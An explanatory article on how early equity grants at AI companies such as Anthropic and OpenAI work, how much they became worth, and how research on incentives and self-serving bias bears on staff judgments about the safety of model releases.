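# Early Equity Pay at AI Companies and Its Conflict With Their Missions

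## How early equity grants work and what they became worth

Early equity pay gives a company's founders and first employees part of its ownership while that ownership is still cheap. Most technology startups do it. At a few AI companies with a stated public purpose, it has had the odd effect of giving these people fortunes whose size depends on the company's commercial success. That success may be compatible with the public purpose, but the two may also conflict. For instance, when a safety test would delay a profitable product, the people deciding whether to run it have a financial stake in avoiding the delay.

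The main cases are OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a nonprofit and added a for-profit arm in 2019. OpenAI's *Built to benefit everyone* gives the company's mission as ensuring that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can outperform people at most paid work, "benefits all of humanity". The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, controls the business, which has the same mission. Seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, in 2021. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the filing that US law requires before a company sells shares to the public, gives the company's purpose as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit.

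Both businesses are public benefit corporations, which issue shares and seek profits like any other company. Their directors, however, must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the public benefit stated in its charter. This duty falls on directors, so shareholders still gain as much from a rise in the share price as they would in an ordinary company.

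### Shares, options and other grants

A share is a unit of ownership. If a company has a billion shares, the holder of one gets a billionth of whatever is left for owners when the company pays out profits or is sold. Shares usually carry votes, though companies can issue shares without them.

Startups seldom give employees shares outright. The most common early grant is a stock option, a right to buy a share later at a price fixed on the day of the grant, known as the exercise price. The holder profits if the share becomes worth more than that price. At Anthropic, the average exercise price on outstanding options was $2.91 when the company listed at $83 a share, so an employee with options on 1,000 shares at that price could pay $2,910 for stock worth $83,000. If the share price drops below the exercise price, the option isn't worth using unless the price recovers.

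A restricted stock unit is a promise to give an employee a share once they have met certain conditions, usually a period of service. The employee pays nothing for the share, so the unit keeps some value as long as the company does. Companies tend to switch from options to these units as they grow, because options with a high exercise price are expensive to exercise and offer new recruits less.

For years, OpenAI's for-profit arm gave staff profit participation units, which were claims on its future profits, instead of ordinary shares. According to Sacra's *OpenAI capped-profit compensation model*, the earliest investors and employees were first in line for those profits and could collect up to 100 times their stake. Anything beyond that limit would have gone to the nonprofit. In practice the units worked much like shares, because staff could sell them to investors at prices that followed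 the company's valuation. OpenAI replaced the units with ordinary, uncapped shares when it restructured in 2025.

### From grant to money

Employees gain ownership of an equity grant over time, on a vesting schedule. In the United States, the schedule usually lasts four years. Nothing vests until the end of the first year, when a quarter vests at once, and the rest vests monthly or quarterly after that. Someone who leaves after two years keeps half. Private companies often add a second condition to restricted stock units, so employees receive the shares only after the company goes public or is sold.

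Meanwhile the stake shrinks. Each time the company issues new shares to raise money or to pay new staff, everyone who already holds shares owns a smaller fraction of the total, an effect known as dilution. If a grant begins as a fraction s of the company, and later issues hand fractions d1, d2 and so on of the enlarged company to newcomers, then at a valuation V the grant is worth

s × (1 − d1) × (1 − d2) × … × V

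Four share issues of 16% each cut a stake roughly in half. The holder doesn't necessarily lose money, because investors usually put in new money when they think the company is worth more than before, and the company's value can grow much faster than the stake shrinks.

Even vested shares in a private company are hard to turn into cash. They aren't traded on a stock exchange, and the company normally has to approve any buyer. Employees may be able to sell some of their shares in a tender offer, in which the company arranges for chosen investors to buy them or buys them back itself. They can also sell after an initial public offering (IPO), when the shares are listed on a stock market and anyone can buy them, though insiders usually have to sell in stages. If a larger firm buys the company, employees may receive cash or the buyer's shares.

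### Why startups pay in equity

A young company has little cash and no steady revenue to borrow against, yet it competes for engineers with large firms that can pay far higher salaries. Equity lets it offer recruits something that could become very valuable without spending cash now, and vesting gives them a reason to stay for years. Founders and investors also want staff to care about the company's value, which is harmless enough at a firm whose only aim is to increase that value.

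*The Real Risk Calculation for Early Startup Employees* (Walker, 2025), by the head of data research at Carta, a firm that keeps share registers for startups, reports that the first hire at an American startup typically receives 1.5% to 2% of the company, the fifth about 0.5% and the tenth about 0.2%. Most startups fail, leaving employees with worthless shares, often after years of reduced salary. A modest success may not pay much either. If dilution halves a tenth hire's 0.2% stake and the company sells for $50 million, the stake brings at most $50,000 before tax, and less if investors have a contractual right to recover their money first.

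A sale can also leave employees with unvested grants. Walker explains that many contracts speed up vesting only if a buyer acquires the company and then dismisses the employee. If a larger firm hires away the executives and the best engineers without acquiring the company, that condition isn't met. Walker's example was Windsurf, a coding startup that lost its leaders this way in 2025 before another company, Cognition, took on the remaining team.

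Early equity is a gamble that usually fails, and the fortunes at Anthropic and OpenAI are rare exceptions. When judging the people who hold them, it matters that many early staff accepted a real chance of ending up with nothing, and that few could have had today's figures in mind when they signed.

### How the entry price separates early holders from later ones

Two hypothetical employees of the same AI company each receive equity worth $500,000 when granted. The first joins when investors value the company at $1 billion, so the grant is 0.05% of the company, and later share issues halve that stake. The second joins at a valuation of $350 billion and is not diluted. If the company then lists at $1.5 trillion, the first employee's stake is worth $375 million and the second's about $2.1 million.

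| | Early hire | Later hire |
|---|---|---|
| Valuation at grant | $1 billion | $350 billion |
| Value of grant | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Stake at grant | 0.05% | about 0.00014% |
| Stake at listing | 0.025% | about 0.00014% |
| Value at $1.5 trillion | $375 million | about $2.1 million |
| Multiple of original value | 750 | about 4.3 |

The later hire would have needed a grant of $87.5 million to match the early hire. If both grants were options with exercise prices set at the company's valuation when they were granted, each holder would pay $500,000 to turn them into shares. That is a trivial amount for the early hire but nearly a quarter of the later hire's proceeds. If the company's value fell back below $350 billion, the later hire's options would be worthless, while the early hire would still be very rich.

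The two people in the table could have the same job and still be in different financial positions, because they joined at different times. Early holders, meaning founders and employees whose equity dates from a low valuation, therefore need to be considered separately from staff in general.

### Anthropic's listing in November 2026

Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq on November 19, 2026, at $83 a share, which valued it at $1.5 trillion. Fore (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth*, put the combined holdings of Anthropic's roughly 5,300 employees at $232 billion, an average of about $44 million each, and reported that at least 400 early hires held $100 million or more.

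EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion* (2026) calculates its total by multiplying the listing price by the 1.77 billion shares under option and the 1.03 billion restricted stock units in the company's prospectus. Employees would keep less than that, because option holders would have to pay about $5.2 billion to exercise and everyone owes tax. The restricted stock units, worth about $85 billion, had not yet met their service condition on the day of the listing, so employees still had to stay at the company to earn them. But the total also leaves out any shares that employees already owned.

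The average of $44 million is a poor guide to what the typical employee held. Anthropic published only totals, so the only estimates of the distribution come from outside modeling. Hill, an investment firm that specializes in private companies, estimated that 598 employees other than the founders held at least $100 million, according to Fore (2026), in *There are now more centimillionaires at Anthropic than all of L.A*. It also estimated that up to 2,800 had more than $10 million and that nearly all the rest were millionaires, according to Cameron (2026), in *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO*.

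If Hill is roughly right, an employee in the middle of the ranking has about $10 million, less than a quarter of the average. The roughly 2,500 people below that line hold at most $25 billion, about a tenth of the total. The top 598, a ninth of the workforce, hold at least $60 billion and probably much more. These figures come from a model, and the gap between "at least 400" and 598 for the same group suggests how imprecise they are. But we would expect such an uneven distribution at a company that grew this fast, because earlier employees got much lower entry prices. The average option holder had a price of $2.91 and a gain of more than 28 times. Someone whose grant dated from June 2026, when Fortune (2026) described Anthropic as a $965 billion company, had gained perhaps 50%.

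Larger totals in the press include more people and use a higher share price. The $433 billion that Fore reported includes the seven cofounders as well as the employees, and uses the first day's closing price of $97.17, though the shares fell back to around $88 within days. The cofounders held about $20 billion each at the listing price and have pledged to give most of it away. The employees' pool has 2.8 billion shares, so each $1 change in the share price changes its value by $2.8 billion. The first day's rise alone added almost $40 billion to the pool on paper.

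For comparison, Google's 2004 listing, long a well-known example of sudden employee wealth, created about 1,000 paper millionaires, according to *还没IPO，OpenAI 600名员工已套现66亿美元* (2026), a commentary from the Chinese technology outlet 36氪.

### What OpenAI's staff hold

OpenAI is still private and has filed confidentially to go public, so outsiders know only roughly how much equity its employees hold. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* reported that after the 2025 restructuring, employees and investors other than the Foundation and Microsoft together owned around 47% of the company. At that October's $500 billion valuation, their stake was worth $235 billion, of which employees probably held far less than the total. New share issues have since diluted the stake. A purported register of OpenAI's owners that has circulated online lists no equity for Sam Altman, the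 chief executive, but The VC Corner, a newsletter on startup finance, noted that the document is labeled "estimated/reconstructed" and is not an official disclosure.

Tender offers give firmer numbers because employees sell their shares for cash. OpenAI's staff sold about $1.5 billion of equity in 2024 and $6.6 billion in October 2025. In August 2026, current and former employees sold roughly $7 billion more, this time to OpenAI itself, at a valuation of $852 billion, according to 金融界's *传OpenAI回购70亿美元员工持股为潜在IPO做准备 估值维持8520亿美元* (2026), a report on a Chinese financial news site. These sales total about $15 billion in cash before any public listing.

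The October 2025 sale also gives some idea of how much individuals held. About 600 people took part, 36氪 reported. Some 75 of them sold the maximum of $30 million each, and the other 525 averaged about $8.3 million. Those 75 must have held at least $30 million each, but the figures don't show how much more. Staff could sell only equity they had held for two years, so the money went to people with older, cheaper grants and not to recent recruits.

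An employee share sale at Anthropic earlier in 2026 totaled less than the $5 billion to $6 billion that investors had reportedly been ready to spend. 金融界 suggests one possible reason, which is that employees expected a better price after the listing. Employees who kept their shares for that reason gave up available cash to bet on the company's future value.

OpenAI has delayed its own listing. In August 2026 its finance chief, Sarah Friar, told staff that it would go public in 2027 or sooner (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says*). By December the company expected to list in the first half of 2027. It was trying to raise up to $20 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, after investors showed too little interest in a September plan to raise $30 billion at $1.4 trillion or more (EconoTimes, 2026, *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues*).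 Even at the lower valuation, an employee's shares would be worth up to 47% more than in the August tender offer. In a memo reported days later, cofounder Greg Brockman made "time-discounted revenue" the company's guiding measure ahead of the listing (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI makes revenue its ‘north star’ ahead of its planned IPO*).

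## Why a shareholder's gain can differ from the mission

Economists usually recommend equity pay to resolve conflicts between a company's owners and its managers, a central idea of the agency theory that Michael Jensen and William Meckling set out in 1976. Owners want managers to raise the company's value, but a manager on a fixed salary gains little from doing so. Carline, Pryshchepa and Wang (2023), in *CEO Compensation Incentives and Playing It Safe*, explain that managers whose wealth and job both depend on one firm may also turn down risky projects that would make shareholders richer. Shares and options give managers a reason to accept those projects.

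A company with a mission has promised to serve people who own no shares in it. Equity brings employees' interests closer to those of shareholders, but not to those of the public. Economists use the term "negative externality" for harm that a company causes to outsiders without paying for it. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter in the Harvard Law Review, treats the dangers of AI as negative externalities. It cites the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales, who argue that regulation can't make companies bear the cost of every such harm. They add that preventing harm can be cheaper than repairing it, as when leaving coal unburned costs less than cleaning the atmosphere later.

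### A simple model of the payoff

An employee's financial reward from a company is roughly

salary + s × V

where s is the fraction of the company the employee owns and V is the company's value. Edmans, Fang and Lewellen (2016), in *Equity Vesting and Investment*, use a fuller version for chief executives, which separates the shares an executive will sell this quarter from those they will sell later.

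For a shareholder, V can't fall below zero because shareholders have limited liability. People with claims against the company can take its assets but normally can't take the shareholders' homes or savings. The formula also has no term for harm to outsiders. If a product injures people, the shareholder loses money only to the extent that lawsuits, fines or lost customers reduce V.

For a worker with a salary and no shares, s is zero. If the company grows by a tenth, this worker might get a small raise. If it collapses, someone earning $300,000 a year who needs six months to find another job loses $150,000. The worker therefore has a financial reason to dislike large gambles, including ones that would benefit the public. Harm to outsiders doesn't reduce this worker's income either, so a plain salary removes the reward for a dangerous release but doesn't add one for preventing it.

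### A worked example

Suppose an AI company worth $1 trillion can release a new model. The release has a 95% chance of adding $100 billion to the company's value and a 5% chance of causing a disaster that destroys the company and does $5 trillion of harm to other people. These figures are invented, and nobody knows the probabilities for any actual model.

The company's expected gain is

0.95 × $100 billion − 0.05 × $1 trillion = $45 billion

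An employee who owns 0.025% of the company, like the hypothetical early hire at listing, can expect to gain $11.25 million. Counting the harm to everyone else, the expected result is

$45 billion − 0.05 × $5 trillion = −$205 billion

This leaves out the benefits to users, who often value a product at more than they pay for it. Those benefits would have to reach about $216 billion in the successful case to cancel the expected loss.

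The answer depends heavily on the probability of disaster:

| Probability of disaster | Company's expected gain | Expected gain of a 0.025% holder | Expected result including outside harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $89 billion | $22.25 million | $39 billion |
| 2% | $78 billion | $19.5 million | −$22 billion |
| 5% | $45 billion | $11.25 million | −$205 billion |
| 10% | −$10 billion | −$2.5 million | −$510 billion |

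Below about 1.6%, the release is worthwhile for both shareholders and the world as a whole. Between about 1.6% and 9.1%, it is still worthwhile for shareholders but not for the world, so their interests conflict. Above about 9.1%, shareholders also lose on average, so they have their own reason to stop it. If the outside harm were $50 trillion, the world's threshold would fall to about 0.2%, while the shareholders' threshold would stay at about 9.1%.

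A smaller stake doesn't change these thresholds, but it reduces the amount of money involved. The hypothetical later hire, with about 0.00014% of the company, would expect to gain only about $64,000 from the release at a 5% risk.

Stock options can make the conflict worse. Suppose an employee has options on 0.025% of the company, with an exercise price set at the current $1 trillion valuation. If the release succeeds, the options gain $25 million. If it fails, they become worthless, but exercising them today would bring no profit either, so the employee loses only the chance of a later rise in the share price. The employee might therefore favor the release even at a 20% risk of disaster. Economists call this payoff convex because the holder shares fully in gains but not in losses.

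Most early holders have a great deal to lose if the share price falls. When the exercise price is a tiny fraction of the share price, as with the average option at Anthropic's listing, the option gains and loses value almost exactly as a share does.

### How far liability would help

Courts could make a company pay for the harm it causes. In the example, this wouldn't change the shareholders' expected gain, because the disaster would already have wiped out the company. Liability matters more if the business would otherwise survive the disaster. In that case, with the same probabilities and no liability, shareholders would expect to gain $95 billion from the release. With full liability, the victims could take the whole company, which would lower the expected gain to $45 billion. The victims would still have $4 trillion in claims that nobody could pay.

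Liability works much better when a company can afford to pay for the harm it causes. If the disaster did $500 billion of damage and left the business intact, the company could pay for all of it. Shareholders would then expect to gain $70 billion, the same as the net expected gain for the company and its victims combined. For larger harms, a government could require insurance in advance. A fairly priced policy covering the full $5 trillion would cost $250 billion, so the company would cancel the release. It's unclear whether any insurer could cover a loss that large.

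Lenders face a milder version of the same problem. When a firm has borrowed heavily, shareholders keep the gains from a successful gamble, while lenders bear part of the losses if it fails. Chesney, Stromberg and Wagner (2017), in *Managerial incentives to take asset risk*, argue that ordinary shares can also give managers substantial incentives to take risks once you account for borrowing. People outside an AI company are in a worse position than its lenders, since they never agreed to the risk and earn no interest for bearing it.

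### Why a wealthy holder may be more cautious

The expected values above treat a dollar gained and a dollar lost as equally important, but the loss probably matters more to someone with nearly all their wealth in one company. Take an employee with a $250 million stake and $10 million in other savings, and suppose that each doubling of wealth adds the same amount to their well-being, a common assumption in economics. This employee would accept the release only if the probability of disaster were below 2.7%. That is far lower than the 9.1% at which shareholders break even on average, and not much above the 1.6% at which the world does.

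Ignoring tax, the threshold would rise to 6.7% if the same employee first sold half the stake for $125 million. The sale would weaken their incentive to release, because they would gain less from a success, but it would also weaken their fear of disaster, because they would keep the $125 million if the company collapsed.

Shue and Townsend (2017), in *How do Quasi-Random Option Grants Affect CEO Risk-Taking?*, describe two opposing effects of options on risk-taking. The convex payoff encourages executives to take risks, but options also make their wealth more sensitive to the share price, which can lead cautious executives to take less risk. Theory alone can't establish which effect is stronger.

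Billings, Moon and colleagues (2019), in *Can Employee Stock Options Contribute to Less Risk-Taking?*, found signs of both. They measured how much managers' option wealth would rise if the share price became more volatile, which finance researchers call vega. As vega rose from low to moderate levels, firms spent more on research and development (R&D) and got more profit and patents from it. At higher levels these increases tapered off, mostly where managers had a lot of wealth in the firm. The pattern for R&D spending was weaker when the researchers looked only at changes over time for each chief executive.

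A catastrophe could also hurt the holder directly. In the example, the employee with 0.025% would oppose the release if they valued their own losses in a disaster, beyond the loss of the shares, at more than $225 million. An equal share of the harm would be far less, because $5 trillion spread over 8 billion people is $625 each. The risk of death could deter them more, since few people would accept a 5% chance of dying for $25 million. But some might accept a chance of one in a thousand, which is about the yearly risk in the most dangerous occupations. If the disaster would kill everyone, that chance amounts to 8 million expected deaths. Holders who fear for their own lives have a reason to avoid the risk, but that fear reflects only the danger to themselves or their families, not to the billions of other people.

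Equity can also give employees a reason to be careful. A company with a record of unsafe products may lose customers for years, and an employee who can't sell their shares soon will lose money too. Edmans and colleagues note that equity a chief executive plans to hold for the long term may discourage short-term thinking. This incentive protects the public best when customers can trace the harm to the company and the company survives long enough to lose their business. It adds no protection in the trillion-dollar example, because the shares have already lost all their value.

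Shareholders may have moral reasons for restraint as well. According to *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, Hart and Zingales think shareholders care about social harm to the extent that they feel responsible for it. A shareholder with too few votes to affect the outcome may therefore sell to a buyer who plans to run the company less responsibly. An employee who helps decide whether to release a model has much more influence, and so may feel more responsible.

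### Evidence on pay and risk-taking

Most of the evidence is about chief executives, because listed companies must publish their pay. But companies choose how to pay their executives, which makes the evidence hard to interpret. A board that already wants a bold strategy may grant more options for that reason, so options and risk-taking can occur together even when the options don't cause the risk-taking.

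*Managerial incentives and risk-taking* (Coles, Daniel and Naveen, 2006) found that firms spent relatively more on R&D and less on buildings and equipment when their chief executives had higher vega, meaning that the executives' wealth rose more with the volatility of the firm's stock. These firms also borrowed more and concentrated on fewer lines of business. Riskier firms also tended to choose pay with higher vega, so the influence ran both ways.

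Shue and Townsend avoided this problem using data on large and midsize American companies from 1992 to 2010. Many boards fixed option grants for about two years at a time. Under one kind of plan, the chief executive received options of the same value each year until a new cycle began, when the value typically jumped. Shue and Townsend predicted the dates of these jumps from the length of the previous cycle, so current conditions at the firm couldn't affect the prediction. They checked whether the firm's share price became more volatile at those times.

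They also ran a second test, using plans that granted the same number of options each year. When share prices rose across an industry, these grants became more valuable, while fixed-value grants did not. The two tests gave similar results. A 10% increase in new options raised the volatility of the share price by 2.8% to 4.2%. Most of the increase came from borrowing, and the effect on investment was small and generally not statistically significant. This is good evidence that options cause risk-taking, but taking on more debt is a different kind of risk from releasing an unsafe product.

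Hayes, Lemmon and Qiu (2012) reached a different conclusion in *Stock Options and Managerial Incentives for Risk Taking* by studying a change in accounting rules. From December 2005, American companies had to count the fair value of options as an expense, and options then fell by about 17 percentage points as a share of chief executives' pay. If options had been an important cause of risk-taking, firms should have become safer, but the researchers found little sign of this.

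Shue and Townsend object that many firms replaced the options with shares that vested only if the company met performance targets, which can reward risk in a similar way. They also point out that the rule applied to every firm at once, leaving no unaffected group for comparison. Carline and colleagues addressed the second problem by comparing firms that had relied heavily on options with firms that had used them less. They estimated risk from each firm's mix of businesses instead of its share price. The firms that had relied heavily on options cut their total risk by about 8% relative to the others, mostly by moving into safer lines of business with weaker growth prospects.

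On average, options seem to make executives somewhat bolder. Carline and colleagues regard the later caution as a loss because it left shareholders worse off. None of these studies of financial risk examines whether people outside the firms gained or lost.

### Evidence on product safety

Product recalls are closer to the concern about AI, because a faulty product can hurt people who own no shares. Adam Wowak, Michael Mannor and Kaitlin Wowak studied 386 chief executives from 2004 to 2011 at food, consumer product, drug and medical device companies regulated by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). According to Gilroy (2015), in *Throwing caution to the wind*, chief executives who received a larger share of their pay as options over two years had more recalls in the following year. Raising options from 25% to 75% of pay increased the probability of a recall by 35%, according to a newsletter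 by Chandler (2016), *Stock options*.

This association may not be causal, because boards that want fast product launches may both grant more options and tolerate more mistakes. The effect also nearly disappeared among founders who were still chief executive. Morgenson (2015), in *Safety Suffers as Stock Options Propel Executive Pay Packages*, suggests that these founders may be more careful because they usually own many shares and see the company's conduct as part of their own reputation. That explanation would support the view that a large stake can encourage care.

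A later study, *CEO Stock Ownership, Recall Timing, and Stock Market Penalties* (Darby, Ketchen and colleagues, 2023), found the reverse for shares. It examined 2,144 recalls by 50 medical device companies from 2002 to 2015. Companies whose chief executives owned more stock took longer to recall faulty devices, and the delay was greater when the defect was more dangerous. A 2% increase in the chief executive's holding was associated with a 26-day delay, according to the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign's *Paper: CEO stock ownership affects medical device recall timing*.

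The delays didn't help shareholders either. Waiting another three weeks nearly doubled the average fall in share price after a recall. If executives were trying to protect the value of their shares, the delays worked against them. They may have hoped the problem would prove minor, or misjudged it because they wanted it to be minor. Either way, the risk of a larger fall didn't make them act quickly.

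### Evidence on the timing of rewards

Edmans and colleagues asked whether chief executives cut investment when they were about to be able to sell shares. They studied 26,724 quarters of company data, with pay records from 2006 to 2010. Boards had usually set the vesting dates years earlier, so the dates were unlikely to reflect a firm's current opportunities. When more equity vested, chief executives sold more shares and investment grew more slowly. For the median firm, with assets of $856 million, a one-standard-deviation increase in vesting equity was associated with a cut in investment of about $1.8 million a year. Companies were also more likely to issue optimistic earnings forecasts in quarters when more equity vested, and executives often sold soon afterward.

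These cuts could have been sensible if the executives had been wasting money before. Edmans and colleagues looked for other signs that efficiency had improved, such as lower operating costs relative to sales, and found none. But they couldn't observe whether each canceled project was worthwhile. Edmans (2019) acknowledges in *The long term consequences of short term incentives* that it is easier to show that incentives change a decision than to show that the change destroys long-term value. For an AI company, the nearest parallel would be spending on safety research that lowers profits now and pays off for shareholders years later, if at all.

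### How far the findings apply to startup staff

Most employees, unlike a chief executive, can't change a whole company's strategy. *Employee Stock Options* (Chen, 2025), a literature review for a Swedish government agency, describes the resulting free-rider problem. In a large firm, one worker's effort barely affects the share price, so owning shares gives that worker little reason to behave differently. But the review also cites research on jobs where one person's mistake can ruin the whole product, as in aircraft assembly. In such jobs, one person's decision can matter even at a large firm.

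Some AI staff have that kind of influence. Suppose an employee's objection would delay a launch and cost a $1 trillion company 0.1% of its value, or $1 billion. It would cost the early hire with 0.025% about $250,000, and the later hire about $1,400. The free-rider argument is convincing for the later hire, but much less so for an early holder whose opinion can decide the matter.

Studies of non-executive employees suggest that options and shares affect corporate risk-taking differently. Chang, Fu and colleagues (2015) found in *Non-executive employee stock options and corporate innovation* that giving these employees options increased innovation, mainly by encouraging risk-taking. The effect was stronger where employees mattered more for innovation. Bova, Kolev and colleagues (2015) found in *Non-Executive Employee Ownership and Corporate Risk* that companies tended to take less risk when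 such employees held shares. Early options at a very successful company behave much like shares, so the second result is probably the better guide to early holders at Anthropic. It suggests that they may be wary of gambles that could destroy the company.

Chen, Ofosu and colleagues (2025), in *Rank-and-File Employee Stock Options and Workplace Safety*, found that stock options for ordinary staff reduced work-related injuries, which they attribute to lower staff turnover and better cooperation. This result may not carry over to AI safety, because workplace accidents endanger the employees themselves, while a dangerous AI model could mainly hurt people who have never worked for the company.

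The sums also differ greatly. The chief executives in the study by Edmans and colleagues held an average of $5.7 million in unvested equity. If the outside estimates for Anthropic are roughly right, its middle-ranked employee held nearly twice as much at the listing, and several hundred held many times more. The comparison is rough because the chief executives also owned vested shares. Still, few people in these studies of ordinary staff can have held nearly as much. Stakes of that size could make employees more protective of the company, more eager for it to grow, or both.

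## How owning shares affects who joins and how staff judge risk

In the example of the trillion-dollar company, everyone knew the probability of disaster. Real employees have to estimate it from incomplete tests, and a small error can reverse the decision. At a 2% risk, the release costs the world $22 billion on average, while at 1% it brings a net gain of $39 billion. An employee who cares only about the world but estimates the risk at 1%, when a neutral person would estimate 2%, will sincerely approve a harmful release.

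Owning shares could push estimates in that direction without anyone intending it. A rising share price could also change who makes the estimates, because it affects who applies to the company and who stays.

### Experiments on self-serving judgment

Psychologists call it self-serving bias when people interpret ambiguous evidence in their own favor and believe they are being fair. *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) reviews experiments on the bias and traces it to people evaluating information selectively. It also reports finding the bias in real negotiations between teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania.

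Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997), in *Creating Convergence*, ran one such experiment with 98 business students in pairs. One student played a plaintiff suing for $100,000 after a collision between a car and a motorcycle, and the other played the defendant. Both read the same 27 pages of evidence and guessed what a judge had awarded based on that evidence. Students earned money or course points for accurate guesses, so neither side had a reason to skew their guesses. Plaintiffs still guessed about $21,800 more than defendants on average, and the judge had awarded $30,560. About a third of these pairs failed to settle within half an hour, although every five minutes of delay cost each side $5,000 in simulated legal fees.

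Other pairs also had to list the weaknesses in their own case before negotiating. Their guesses differed by only about $4,700, and 96% of them settled. Warning people about the bias had not worked in earlier experiments, because they expected it in their opponents but not in themselves. An AI company could easily adapt the listing exercise by asking anyone who recommends a release to write out the best case against it first.

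Conflicts of interest can bias professionals too. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, gave 139 working auditors five accounting problems that the rules didn't clearly settle. Half the auditors read that the company under review had hired them, and half that an outside investor had. The first group approved the company's accounts 29% of the time and the second group 21%. The difference is modest, and the auditors' own valuations differed in the same direction but not by a statistically significant amount. But the client was imaginary, and the auditors had reason to be on guard against bias. They had all recently come from Arthur Andersen, an accounting firm that shut down after a conviction for obstructing justice, and they had just signed a consent form titled "Auditor independence and bias".

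A second experiment by Moore and colleagues is more relevant to equity because it varied people's pay. The researchers put 112 members of the public into groups of four: a buyer and a seller of a fictional company, and an agent for each. The agents first advised their clients. Each agent then gave the experimenters a private valuation, and earned a bonus if it was close to an expert panel's figure of $14 million. Sellers' agents valued the company at $17.6 million on average and buyers' agents at $9.8 million, a gap of nearly $8 million. When the researchers asked how much their role had affected their valuations, sellers' agents put the effect at $0.89 million and buyers' agents at $0.13 million, about $1 million in total.

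Some agents in this experiment received a flat $9, some shared in their client's gains, and some hoped for further business from the client. The type of pay made no significant difference to their private valuations, and even agents on a flat fee favored their own side. This seems to count against blaming equity for biased judgment, since working for one side was enough to bias people, and employees of an AI company that paid only cash would still be working for one side. Moore and colleagues suggest that money may even change beliefs less than loyalty does, because people who argue for a conclusion to earn a fee can explain their behavior by the fee and don't need to believe what they said.

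But only 56 people played agents, across three kinds of pay, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. Each of them had only a few dollars at stake, far less than an Anthropic employee with $10 million in shares. The bias may also build up over a career. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006), in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, call this process "moral seduction" and argue that professionals are often unaware of how far a conflict of interest has compromised them.

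### What disclosure can repair

*The Limits of Transparency* (Loewenstein, Cain and Sah, 2011) describes experiments in which disclosing a conflict of interest, the usual remedy, made matters worse. In one, advisers helped other people guess the value of a jar of coins, and earned more when the guess was too high. Advisers who had to disclose this incentive exaggerated more than those who could keep it secret. Guessers who were told about the conflict didn't discount the advice enough to offset the extra exaggeration, so they earned less than guessers who weren't told.

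In another experiment, advisers gained if their listeners chose the worse of two lotteries. Among listeners advised to choose it, 52% did so when the adviser did not disclose this conflict of interest, and 81% did so when the adviser disclosed it. Listeners who knew about the conflict trusted the advice less, but they also felt that rejecting it would amount to calling the adviser corrupt. They felt less pressure to follow the advice when they could decide in private, had time to think, or learned about the conflict from someone else.

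Disclosure works better when people can avoid the conflict. In *Nothing to Declare*, Sah and Loewenstein (2014) had advisers tell other people how many dots on a grid were filled in, and rewarded the advisers when those people guessed high. When advisers had no choice about the reward, those who had to disclose it overstated a count of 409 dots by 92 on average, while those who didn't have to disclose it overstated the count by 29. In the next experiment, advisers could choose a reward for accuracy instead. The conflicted reward was chosen by 63% of advisers when their choice would stay secret, but by only 33% when they would have to disclose it. Listeners were right 35% of the time with disclosure and 14% without it.

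Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, doubt that the more encouraging lab results on disclosure apply elsewhere. They argue that disclosure works best in experiments that make the adviser's deliberate lying unrealistically obvious. An employee's low estimate of risk is much harder to discount when they have sincerely talked themselves into it.

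Colleagues at an AI company already know that nearly everyone there owns shares, so announcing it at a meeting adds little. Outsiders who read the company's safety report don't know what its writers stand to gain. If a company had to publish the shareholdings of the staff who help decide whether a model is safe, some of them might ask for cash instead, provided the company offered them the choice. Advisers in the dot experiment similarly turned down the conflicted reward.

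### First-person accounts from AI staff

Joe Carlsmith's *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* is one of the fullest accounts by an employee. Carlsmith left Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, in late 2025 to help Anthropic design Claude's character. He thinks AI has a double-digit percentage chance of destroying humanity's future, and he lists equity among the things that could make an employee less willing to push for steps that hurt the company commercially.

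A reader asked why Carlsmith would accept shares at all, given that the job might involve concluding that a model was unsafe. Carlsmith distinguished bias in judging the evidence from a simpler conflict of interest, in which the best outcome for a shareholder isn't the best outcome for the world. An employee could judge the evidence accurately and still have this conflict. Carlsmith thought both problems affect anyone who influences trade-offs between safety and revenue, especially leaders, because they have the most equity and influence.

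Carlsmith agreed that refusing the equity would solve much of the problem, but decided to accept it for now. The reasons included the good that donations could do, financial security, freedom to choose future work and helping family. Carlsmith planned to live in a way that would make it easy to leave Anthropic or cope if the shares lost value, and to reconsider giving up the equity if the role or the situation changed. This plan depends on Carlsmith noticing when the conflict has become serious, but the agents in the valuation experiment noticed only a small part of their own bias. Even if Carlsmith did notice, a rising share price would make it more expensive to give up the equity.

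An Anthropic employee who replied to the same post was less worried. This person owned equity and could not recall ever thinking about their shares when arguing inside the company for commercially costly steps. They believed friends, colleagues and the status of the job distorted their views far more. Another reader objected that people can't see everything that influences them, and the employee conceded that outsiders had little reason to be convinced. The experiments give some support to both. People do underestimate their own bias, but Moore and colleagues found that the strongest influence was a person's role rather than their pay.

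Another commenter suggested that owning shares could sometimes make a call for caution more persuasive. If an employee argues for a delay that would cost everyone money, including themselves, colleagues can't easily dismiss them as having nothing to lose. The commenter thought this helps mostly inside the company. Outsiders often assume that warnings about AI are good for business, so they are more likely to trust someone with no stake.

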